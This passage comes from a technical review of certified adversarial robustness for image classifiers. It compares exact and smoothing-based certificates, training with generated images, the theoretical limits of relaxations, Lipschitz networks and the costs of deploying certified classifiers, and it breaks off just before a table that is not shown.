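| | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | generated | 92.7 | – | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Adversarial | – | – | – | – |
| | Smoothing, Wide-ResNet | none | 85.9 | – | 63.8 |
| | Smoothing, vision transformer | pretraining | 91.2 | – | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Adversarial | – | – | – | – |
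| | Smoothing with a diffusion model | pretraining | 77.1 | – | 54.3 |
| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | none | 41.0 | – | 22.4 |

Only the first two rows form a fully matched pair. In that pair, the certified defence scores about 10 points lower on clean accuracy and 5 points lower on attack-tested accuracy, but it provides proofs of robustness for 64% of the images.

The ℓ2 results at 36/255 reverse the 2023 finding. LipNeXt trained without generated images has about the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' study. Its certified accuracy is 3 points higher than that network's accuracy under attack, so it is certainly more robust on the test set. The adversarially trained network was small, and a larger one would probably do better. But even a larger one would have little room to exceed the 92.7% clean accuracy of the largest LipNeXt,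 since the undefended Wide-ResNet that Carlini and colleagues used scores 95.2%.

The table has no certified result for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because training with convex relaxations did not scale to it. Smoothing can certify a small ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet only by certifying a very large ℓ2 radius.

### Smoothing and exact certificates on ImageNet

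At an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothing beats LipNeXt on ImageNet by 36 points in clean accuracy and 32 points in certified accuracy. The two results come from very different systems.

| | Smoothing with a diffusion model | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ImageNet and a larger dataset | ImageNet only |
| Parameters | 552 million for the denoiser, 305 million for the classifier | 2 billion |
| Proof | false with a probability of at most 0.1% per image | exact, apart from rounding |
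| Passes per certificate | 10,000 through both networks | 1 |

Pretraining explains only part of the difference. Carlini and colleagues also list smoothing methods trained on ImageNet alone, and the best of these has 57.0% clean accuracy and 44.6% certified accuracy at radius 1. These figures are 16 and 22 points higher than LipNeXt's, respectively.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that pretraining helps modestly once the classifier has been fine-tuned on denoised images. A Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned this way had 85.9% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A pretrained transformer with the same fine-tuning had 5.3 points higher clean accuracy and 1.7 points higher certified accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the transformer's certified accuracy was 7.3 points higher than the Wide-ResNet's. The two classifiers also differ in size and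 design, so pretraining may not account for all of these gains.

The case for exact certificates rests on certainty and speed. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security depends on an absolute guarantee, and that lowering the rate requires many more noisy copies. The second point is overstated, because a much stricter error probability only slightly reduces the certified radius for the same number of copies.

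The difference in speed is harder to overcome. A service that certifies every answer would need 10,000 times as many network evaluations with smoothing as with LipNeXt.

### Training on generated images

Images from diffusion models have greatly improved adversarial training. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Altstidl and colleagues tested whether such images also help networks with exact certificates. The images came from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each pass through the data still contained 50,000 images, 70% of them generated.

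The paper tests two kinds of network for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and two for ℓ2 changes of 36/255. It refers to LiResNet as GloroNet. The table compares results with and without generated images, keeping the architecture and training length the same. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Norm | CIFAR-10 only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
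| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞ | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| LOT, large | ℓ2 | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 |
| GloroNet, large | ℓ2 | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |

Training with generated images raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and it also raised clean accuracy except for SortNet. SortNet's 5.3-point gain in certified accuracy is partly due to a weak baseline. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 39.72% without any generated images. The gain is about 2 points over that network and 1.4 points over the best earlier published result.

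The two ℓ∞ networks also show that certification at 8/255 does not require interval bounds. When trained with generated images, ℓ∞-dist Net has higher clean and certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP networks, although those were trained without the extra data.

Most of the improvement came from the first million generated images. LOT's certified accuracy was 68.93% with 1 million images, 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. Adversarially trained networks kept improving for longer. Altstidl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two of them gained 2.65 and 2.52 points of accuracy under attack when the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 100 million. The certified networks never had more than 10 million images, but they had already stopped improving between 1 and 10 million.

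Overfitting is a likely explanation. The networks that gained most from generated images were generally those whose clean accuracy had been much higher on training than on test images. Once the generated images had closed this gap, adding more helped little. Training for longer, using larger networks and removing dropout helped further. The later LipNeXt results are consistent with this, because without generated images the largest LipNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy.

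Earlier studies of adversarial training found that accuracy dropped clearly when more than 70% of the training images were generated. The drop was smaller in the two certified architectures that Altstidl and colleagues tested, and training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone.

MTL-IBP was the exception. At 8/255, adding 100,000 generated images raised its clean accuracy from 53.69% to 57.70% but lowered its certified accuracy from 35.08% to 32.04%. With 10 million images, clean accuracy was 94.82% and certified accuracy was zero. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the method cannot benefit from generated data.

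That conclusion seems too strong. Half of this network's training loss was supposed to come from the interval bound, yet the network ended up with the accuracy of an undefended one and no certificates, which suggests that the bound was not working as intended during training. Doubling the training length also delayed the collapse. With 200,000 generated images, certified accuracy was 33.05% after 520 passes, compared with about 21% after 260 passes in an incomplete test. A problem with the training schedule could produce this pattern, so the experiment leaves open whether generated images can help MTL-IBP.

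Certified networks trained with generated images are still far less accurate than empirical defences at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, adding generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28% and its clean accuracy from 24.93% to 27.58%. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, trained with 50 million generated images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under attack.

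### The gap by norm and radius

The next table shows how much lower the clean accuracy of certified networks is than that of adversarially trained networks in each setting. Where no adversarially trained network is available, the table uses an undefended one. This probably overstates the gap, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too.

| Setting | Gap in clean accuracy | Compared with |
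|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 0.1 points | adversarial training, same basic architecture |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.7 points | adversarial training, same basic architecture |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 7 points | adversarial training, same architecture |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30 points | adversarial training, same basic architecture, 2023 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32 to 39 points | best model on RobustBench |
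| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 48 points | best model on RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 3 to 5 points | undefended networks |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, smoothing | 7 to 9 points | the same classifiers, undefended |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0, smoothing | 12 points | the same classifier, undefended |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0, LipNeXt | 48 points | the classifier used for smoothing, undefended |

The gap widens with the radius within each norm, but the same radius can reduce clean accuracy by very different amounts on different datasets. The method also matters. On ImageNet at radius 1, the system with the exact certificate loses about four times as much clean accuracy as the one with the statistical certificate, although they also differ in training data and architecture.

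The 30-point gap at 8/255 is the clearest evidence that obtaining a proof of robustness can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Both networks had the same basic architecture and training images, and attacks succeeded about equally often against them, so the certified network was almost no more robust in measured terms, despite its lower clean accuracy. Fast-IBP, the certified method in that comparison, had a clean accuracy of about 46%. MTL-IBP now reaches about 54% on a different architecture, so repeating the experiment with current methods would probably give a gap nearer 20 points than 30.

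## Why proof costs accuracy

A certified network can lose accuracy because it has to be robust and because a verifier has to be able to prove that it is. Adversarial training imposes only the first requirement. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured 93.8% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 83.5% for an adversarially trained one, a loss of about 10 points. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that certified training on CIFAR-10 lost up to 25 points more than adversarial training, at smaller budgets. The two studies used different networks and budgets, so the losses don't add up exactly, but the need for provability seems to have reduced accuracy more than the need for robustness did.

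Researchers have blamed lower accuracy on a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data, loose bounds that rule out useful functions, training losses that are hard to minimise, and restricted architectures. A conflict in the data would affect every robust network, with or without a proof, so it could explain the drop in accuracy from robustness but not any further drop from requiring a proof. Randomised smoothing also loses accuracy because its noise hides part of the image.

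### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

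Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean, 0.03, is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. Their average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature withstands any budget below 1, but a classifier that relies on it alone is right only 95% of the time.

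Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The bound holds because an attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input from the other class. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature resembles an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature right. Those make up 95% of the data, which limits accuracy under attack to 19%. More training data cannot help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of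 the distribution.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples, though it accepts that other definitions may lead to different conclusions. The objection has merit because, in the example with 10,000 weak features, a typical attacked input is more than three million times as likely to belong to the other class as to its original one. The attacker has arguably changed the correct label, whereas a small change to a photograph normally does not.

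### Image classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues tested whether real images have this kind of overlap. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair of training images | Usual budget |
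|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, images from different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so no two of them can be altered into the same image within that budget.

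Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the allowed change to an input is smaller than r. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

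The task in Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition because its classes follow normal distributions, which extend without limit and so overlap. Their bound also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The measured distances make it unlikely that overlapping classes cause the accuracy loss on these datasets, but they do not rule it out. The theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is also easy to reach, since only one of an image's 3,072 values has to differ by that much. Nor do the measurements show that a network can learn the robust classifier from examples.

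In principle, learning a robust classifier can be much harder than learning an accurate one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple linear rule, the sign of one input number, always gives 100% test accuracy. To be robust, a classifier must learn an arbitrary function on the corners of a hypercube, where the label at one corner gives no information about the others. With 30 dimensions, there are more than a billion corners to learn.

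Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from weak features that an attacker can manipulate, and that robust training stops networks from using those features.

Yang and colleagues' training results also point to a learning problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. Dropout reduced such gaps. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN, another robust method's clean accuracy was 3.5 points below that of ordinary training when neither used dropout, and within 1.5 points when both did.

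The best empirical defence on RobustBench was trained on far more images and has high clean accuracy, which fits this account. Most of the accuracy that classifiers lose on CIFAR-10 when they are made robust therefore seems avoidable, and the loss from making robustness provable needs a different explanation.

### What interval bounds cannot prove

Some robust networks are impossible to certify with loose bounds, so training on such bounds may exclude accurate networks. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit with just three points on a line: −2 and 2, with label −1, and 0, with label +1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. One such classifier is

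f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. At a radius of 0.6 around zero, its lowest value is 0.4. Interval bounds allow both ReLU terms to reach 0.6 at once, although one of them is always zero, and so give −0.2. They can certify the middle point only at radii below 0.5, half the true limit.

A different network can do better, but no ReLU network allows interval bounds to certify all three points at every radius below 1. A network that allowed this would have to output zero at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. Mirman and colleagues proved that if a network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some range strictly between them also include that output. Certification around the point 0 must therefore fail at some radius below 1.

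The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. When points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval bounds cannot certify all of them at radius α if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. That is nine points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at a radius of 0.1. Robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of these points, so the limit comes from the bounds.

Mirman and colleagues present these results as an explanation for the accuracy gap, but an earlier theorem weakens that argument. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired, with interval bounds as close as desired to the exact range. Some network can therefore certify the three points at a radius of 0.99.

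The three-point theorem rules out certification only when the radius reaches the midpoint between classes, and image tests use much smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 is about 30% of the distance from an image to the midpoint of the closest pair. The limit for networks with one hidden layer applies at smaller radii, but the networks in the main comparisons have seven layers.

However, the existence theorem gives no practical way to find a suitable network. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and proves that no efficient construction works in general. Accurate networks that interval bounds can certify can therefore exist, but they may be very large or very hard to find.

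### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which functions a network can represent so that a given bound is exact on every input range. When the input is a single number, interval bounds can be exact for any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but not for every convex one. CROWN's linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can be exact for both the one-directional and the convex functions. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several neurons together, can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one number.

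A tighter bound also makes a larger set of acceptable networks available in training. For example, a network with one hidden layer can represent a convex function with ten bends and a flat stretch by using one neuron per bend. Each neuron can switch on to the left or right of its bend, so 1,024 versions of the network compute the same function. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while a version of CROWN that always uses zero as the lower line is exact for only one.

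With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on very simple functions. The larger of two numbers can be written as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most 1. The ReLU's input then lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation bounds its output above by (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Interval bounds are looser and give 2. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs, although evaluating the maximum at two corners of a box would give its exact range. Networks with almost exact bounds still exist, as they do for intervals.

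These limits matter in practice for networks not trained to be verifiable. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bound that relaxes each layer separately. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it certified only slightly larger radii than Wong and Kolter's faster method. The smallest changes with which PGD fooled the networks were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier because no bound of this kind could close the gap.

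Other kinds of bounds can get past the convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats all the inputs of a neuron jointly instead of first adding them up, and its fast algorithm verified more than any method limited by the barrier could. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier of their own. But these relaxations can be made exact by adding a moderate number of carefully designed neurons to the network or by splitting the input region into parts.

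Complete verifiers also get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. They leave almost no images undecided for MTL-IBP at 8/255, so loose bounds at test time explain almost none of its low accuracy. If loose bounds have a large effect, it must come through training, where the bound helps determine the network's weights.

### Looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results, which is surprising if loose bounds exclude good networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five bounds and verified each network with the bound used to train it. They scored tightness by how much each bound could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the budget grew. The last two columns of the table give certified accuracy.

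| Training bound | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval limits | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's single pass | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

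The hybrid bound hBox treats stable neurons exactly and uses intervals for unstable ones. It is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so with the same weights it can certify every image that intervals can. The best weights for hBox must therefore do at least as well as the best weights for intervals. Training with hBox still produced a worse network than training with intervals, so gradient descent failed to find the best weights for hBox.

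Jovanović and colleagues attribute such failures to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line whose slope is 0 when w is just below zero and 1 when w is just above. Its bound therefore falls from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

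The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When only the first layer's weights change, interval bounds are piecewise linear. The linear bounds of CROWN and of Wong and Kolter include the slope u/(u − l), where u and l also depend on the weights. These ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree reaches 60,000 in the worst case. Such a function can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

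Intervals are the only one of the five bounds that avoids both problems, and they gave the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But five methods are a small sample, and the two properties do not predict the full ranking. CROWN with interval limits has both problems, yet on CIFAR-10 it beat hBox and Wong and Kolter's bound, which have only one each. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and no modified bound beat intervals.

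The paradox also has exceptions, such as the ℓ2 tests by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, where Wong and Kolter's tighter bound did best.

### Smoothing the training loss

A more direct test is to remove the jumps and the poor local optima while keeping the tight bound. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly perturbed copies of the weights. Unlike randomised smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights, and only during training. They proved that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable, so it has no jumps, and that its local optima are shallower.

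The exact average is impractical to compute, so they approximated it in two ways. The slower method, PGPE, perturbs the weights in opposite directions, compares the two losses and moves the weights in the direction with the lower loss, without computing a gradient through the bound. The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network, measured with a strong verifier in every case.

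| Setting | Intervals, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Intervals give the best results in all four settings with ordinary training, but switching to PGPE makes CROWN best in all four. This supports the explanation based on discontinuity and sensitivity, especially on MNIST at 0.3, where smoothing raised CROWN's result by more than seven points.

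The reversal is weaker at large budgets. CROWN leads there by less than half a point, and it has that lead partly because PGPE made interval training worse. Ordinary interval training still gave the best networks at 0.3 and 8/255, and PGPE slightly lowered CROWN's result at 8/255. PGPE is also a weak optimiser, because with 256 perturbed copies each update can explore at most 128 directions in a space with many thousands of weights.

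The faster method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights, which roughly doubles the computation of a normal update. RGS made larger networks feasible. Each pair in the next table gives clean and then certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The results for the largest network come from CTBENCH.

| Training | 281,000 parameters | 1.25 million | 17.2 million |
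|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.92 / 45.36 | – | 67.49 / 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03 / 53.81 | 70.60 / 56.36 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CROWN | 65.43 / 53.16 | – | – |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88 / 54.91 | 72.64 / 59.34 | – |

On the smallest of these networks, which has five layers, replacing intervals with CROWN raised clean accuracy by more than 10 points and certified accuracy by almost 8. Adding smoothing raised each by about another 2 points. At this budget, the looseness of interval bounds therefore reduced accuracy much more than the difficulty of optimising a tight bound did. On the three-layer network, intervals had done slightly better than CROWN. This fits Balauca and colleagues' expectation that tightness matters more in deeper networks, where errors build up.

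The gain over MTL-IBP is smaller, about one point on the smaller network and two to three on the larger. MTL-IBP also avoids much of the accuracy loss from the interval bound, but does so by giving the bound little weight at small budgets. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer network with CROWN because computing the bound takes too long. They also note that smoothing may not address every cause of the paradox.

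### Lipschitz networks can express accurate classifiers

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 avoid relaxations altogether. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that they are as expressive as ordinary networks for classification, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Any ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing all its scores by L gives a function with constant 1 and the same answers. The constraint limits how steeply the scores can change without restricting the shape of the decision boundary.

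Rescaling alone does not provide useful certificates, because it shrinks the margins along with the Lipschitz constant. For two classes, a better score function is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the boundary is the most accurate one possible, no classifier with the same error has better certificates. With this ideal function, proving robustness does not reduce accuracy.

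Real networks can approximate very complicated boundaries under the constraint. Béthune and colleagues trained one to fit a snowflake-shaped boundary that is almost a fractal, and another to reach 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which it could only do by memorising them. This is strong evidence that the constraint does not prevent a network from fitting its training data, though it shows little about accuracy on new images. Their theorem on what such networks can approximate also assumes a different constraint on the weights from the one in their experiments, which used orthogonal matrices.

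They blame much of the low accuracy in earlier work on the temperature of the training loss, which most software leaves at 1. An ordinary network can lower the loss by making its scores larger, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot. In an artificial example where each class was split into a large group with 90% of its points and a small group with 10%, a network trained at a high temperature treated the small groups as noise. With the temperature adjusted, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

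As the temperature grows without limit, training maximises the average certificate, counting certificates on misclassified inputs as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the two classes do not overlap. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from the loss rather than the architecture, at least at radii smaller than half the distance between the classes.

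Learning from limited data remains a problem. Béthune and colleagues derived a bound on the number of training examples needed that does not depend on network size, and argued that very large networks could therefore train without a risk of overfitting. The later LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 do not support this argument, because the largest networks lost certified accuracy when trained without generated images.

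### What data, size and better bounds could change

More data is most likely to reduce the loss of accuracy that comes from robustness itself, because adversarially trained networks already fit their training images well and fail mainly on new ones. It also helps Lipschitz networks, which can express the right classifiers but overfit small datasets. The limits of these gains are unclear. In experiments by Altstidl and colleagues, certified networks improved little after the first million generated images, and a realistic number of images may not be enough to learn a robust classifier.

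Larger networks have helped certified training more than better optimisation has. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, going from 281,000 to 17.2 million parameters raised the certified accuracy of both interval training and MTL-IBP by more than 10 points. The existence theorem for interval bounds gives a reason to expect some gain from size, but it does not establish how large a network must be or whether training would find the right weights.

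Tighter training bounds could recover more accuracy at small budgets if they became fast enough for larger networks. They look much less promising at 8/255, where training with CROWN bounds produced worse networks than training with interval bounds, even with smoothing. SortNet's higher certified accuracy at this budget suggests that part of the accuracy loss comes from combining ReLU networks with interval bounds, and that a different architecture could avoid it.

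## Using certificates in deployed classifiers

Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images. A deployed classifier receives unlabelled images, and its operator must decide what to do with those it cannot certify. The deployed software may also differ from the mathematical model used in the proof.

### Little evidence of use in service

None of the studies discussed here documents a certified classifier in routine use or in a formal trial, although companies may use them without saying so. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote that robust models of any kind are rarely deployed because their clean accuracy is lower. They cited papers from 2018 and 2021 and did not survey operators, so the claim is weak evidence about current practice.

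The known applications are research demonstrations. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition are prototypes, and proving a property of one does not show that any aircraft uses it. Brau and colleagues point to recent research on Lipschitz networks for segmenting medical images by assigning a class to every pixel. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) mentions malware detection and spam filtering as uses of machine learning, but describes no certified system in service for either.

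### From a benchmark score to a flag on each input

An operator can run a verifier before releasing a classifier or while it is in service. Lorenz and colleagues call running it before release offline certification. The operator runs the verifier on held-out images to estimate how often future predictions will be stable, but predictions made after release have no certificates. In online certification, the operator runs the verifier on every incoming input.

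These certificates show only that a prediction is stable. The operator can use them to measure what share of inputs is not certified, but not how many of the accepted predictions are wrong.

The operator also needs a rule for the flagged inputs. The system can return no prediction, or send the input to a person or another model. The right choice depends on how quickly the application needs a response. A mail server can hold a message for review, but a car that may have detected an obstacle has to act at once.

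### An example with 10,000 inputs

In this invented example, a service receives 10,000 images in a day, none of them attacked. An ordinary classifier would label 9,500 correctly. The service instead uses a certified classifier that labels 8,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 15 percentage points lower.

The verifier proves that 6,800 of the 10,000 predictions are stable at radius ε. Of these, 6,500 are right and 300 are wrong. It flags the other 3,200, of which 1,500 are right and 1,700 are wrong. A benchmark would report 80% clean accuracy and 65% certified accuracy, but the operator sees only that the system flagged 32% of the traffic.

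| Rule for the 3,200 flagged images | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Decline to answer | 6,500 | 300 | 3,200 |
| Human review, 98% correct | 9,636 | 364 | 0 |
| Ordinary classifier, 90% correct on these images | 9,380 | 620 | 0 |

Human review gives the best result but takes almost 27 hours at 30 seconds per image. No image was attacked, so every flag is a false alarm if the aim is to detect attacks. The flags still help find ordinary mistakes, because 53% of the flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 4% of the accepted ones.

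Passing flagged images to the ordinary classifier recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the system is still slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier alone. The 300 stable mistakes account for much of the remaining error because the verifier does not flag them.

### How a fallback model weakens the guarantee

Under the first rule, the system provably classifies 6,500 of these images correctly under any perturbation within ε. Adding the ordinary classifier as a fallback raises clean accuracy but lowers this number.

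Suppose an image has a certified radius of ε, and an attacker moves it by almost ε towards the decision boundary. The certified classifier still gives the right answer, but its certified radius at the new point may be close to zero. If so, the system flags the image and passes it to the ordinary classifier, which may misclassify it.

For a Lipschitz network, moving the input by ε lowers the certified radius by at most ε. An image that starts with a radius of 2ε therefore still has a certified radius of at least ε after any attack within the budget. If 4,600 of the correctly classified images start with a radius that large, the combined system is provably right on those images instead of on 6,500. The loss can be similar in practice. BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls by about a quarter when the radius doubles from 36/255.

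Declining to answer or sending the image to human review avoids this problem, because the verifier flags any attack within the budget that makes the classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise get right. The attacker can only cause more flags. In the example, up to 1,900 of the 6,500 correct and certified images would go unanswered or need manual review.

### Attacks that trigger the fallback

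An attacker may want the system to flag as much traffic as possible, so that reviewers fall behind or the service stops answering. Lorenz and colleagues showed that tampering with training makes this easier. They gave networks a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that the attacker later adds to an input. The pattern made the verifier fail to certify the input, whereas most backdoors make the network misclassify it.

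An attacker can train a backdoored model and supply it to the victim, or add poisoned images to the victim's training data. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness on inputs with the trigger pattern by up to 95 percentage points. This is an extreme case, because a fall that large is possible only where the verifier could certify nearly all inputs beforehand. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to this attack, had little or no effect.

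The certificates remained valid, but tests on clean held-out images did not reveal the backdoor, so the offline estimate greatly overstated how much traffic the system could certify under attack.

### What each certificate takes to compute

The computation needed to certify every input varies widely by method. A Lipschitz network needs one pass per input, smoothing needs thousands, and a complete verifier may run for minutes on a hard image. The table lists the total time for 10,000 inputs processed one after another, calculated from published times.

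| Method and dataset | Time per input | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, ImageNet | about 1 millisecond | 12 seconds |
| Complete verification of an IBP network, CIFAR-10 | 7 seconds | 19 hours |
| Complete verification of a SABR network, CIFAR-10 | 52 seconds | 6 days |
| Smoothing with 100,000 votes, ImageNet | 110 seconds | 13 days |
| Diffusion denoising with 10,000 votes, ImageNet | 564 seconds | 65 days |

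The hardware and image sizes differ, so only the large differences are informative. A service with 10,000 inputs a day would need about 13 machines for ordinary smoothing and 65 for smoothing with a diffusion model. A complete verifier won't finish a single hard image much sooner with more machines unless it can split the search between them. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

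Denoising each image once and skipping the vote would save almost all of this computation but would also give up the certificate. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested such a pipeline on several tasks with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. The table shows the results for the smallest version of the model on unattacked images.

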